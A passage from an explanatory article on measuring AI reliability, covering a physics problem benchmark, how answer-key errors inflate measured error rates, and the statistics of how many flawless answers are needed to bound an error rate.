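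The best results on difficult questions come from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A world expert would typically need up to about a day to solve one, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. One problem is to find how fast hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid. The organisers specified values for quantities such as the axion's mass, so that the answer was a number nobody could guess.

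GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems correctly for an average of under $3 each. Without the internet, it and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46 right. Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which can be solved by applying known methods to a new case and do not require an original theory. They graded only the final numbers, so the reasoning behind a correct answer may still contain an error.

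Models do well on these physics problems but still miscount mugs. The physics problems are well-defined tasks in text, and the model could use code for the calculations. For the mug question, it had only its own reading of a picture.

Even this test had two ambiguous questions. An automated review of the answers after the final runs found that these questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. The organisers adjusted the answer key to allow for this, but warn that other ambiguities may remain. On a test of 50 questions, one mistake in the key moves the score by two percentage points.

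Specialists had written and solved these problems with some care, so larger and cheaper tests are unlikely to have more accurate answer keys. For instance, a language model generated the original AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources. In other tests, the right answer is partly a matter of judgment. One of Elorian's questions shows a painted landscape and asks which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered from. The answer key gives the bottom edge. Three models answered "the lower-left side" on every attempt, and many people would accept either answer.

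Errors in a test's answer key make up a larger share of a model's measured errors as the model improves. Suppose 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a system makes a mistake on only 0.1% of questions. Out of 10,000 questions, the system and the key will disagree on about 110, and the key will be wrong in about 100 of those cases. The measured error rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. A perfect system would score 99%, so its score would not show that it was perfect.

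Having experts recheck every answer marked wrong works well for finding mistakes in the answer key. However, this can raise a system's score but never lower it, because when the system and the key share a mistake, the answer is marked right and no one rechecks it. An unbiased review would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

### What a test without mistakes can establish

Suppose a system answers all n questions on a test correctly, and the answer key has no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. By convention, a value of p is implausible if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n.

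| Questions answered without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 (the size of TheoPhysEval) | 6% |
| 544 (Humanity's First Exam) | 0.55% |
| 3,000 (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9% on similar problems.

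A system has to answer about three million questions without a mistake to support a claim that it makes fewer than one error in a million. If it makes one mistake, the test needs about 4.7 million questions in total, and if it makes two, about 6.3 million. Testing sums is easy, because ordinary software can generate the questions and compute the answers. At one question per second, three million would take 35 days. Running the model on three million research problems like those in physics could cost up to $9 million. Writing and solving that many problems at a day each would take one expert about 12,000 working years.

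The calculation also depends on several assumptions about the questions:

- **They are a random sample of the questions that people will ask.** Three million sums reveal nothing about legal advice. Humanity's First Exam breaks this condition deliberately, because its designers looked for questions that models fail.
- **They are independent of each other.** Asking 3,000 questions 1,000 times each gives three million answers but still samples only 3,000 questions. If a system always fails on one question in 5,000, there is about a 55% chance that the test will include no such question.
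- **The system has not already seen them.** DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private for this reason.
- **The key catches every mistake.** To support a figure of one in a million, it has to be far more accurate than any key described here.

A measured guarantee also holds only while the system stays as it was when tested. Changing the sampling temperature or storing the model's numbers less precisely can invalidate it, and companies often replace the whole model within months.

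A system can also pass by luck at the 95% confidence level. One with a true error rate of exactly one in a million will pass the three-million-question test about one time in twenty. If a company tests 20 such systems independently and announces only the ones that pass, it has a 64% chance of having at least one to announce.

Even a well-run test bounds only the average error rate. A rare kind of question, such as one about an interaction between two unusual drugs, might make up one in ten million of the questions people ask. A system could get every such question wrong, and a test of three million randomly chosen questions would still have a 74% chance of including none of them.
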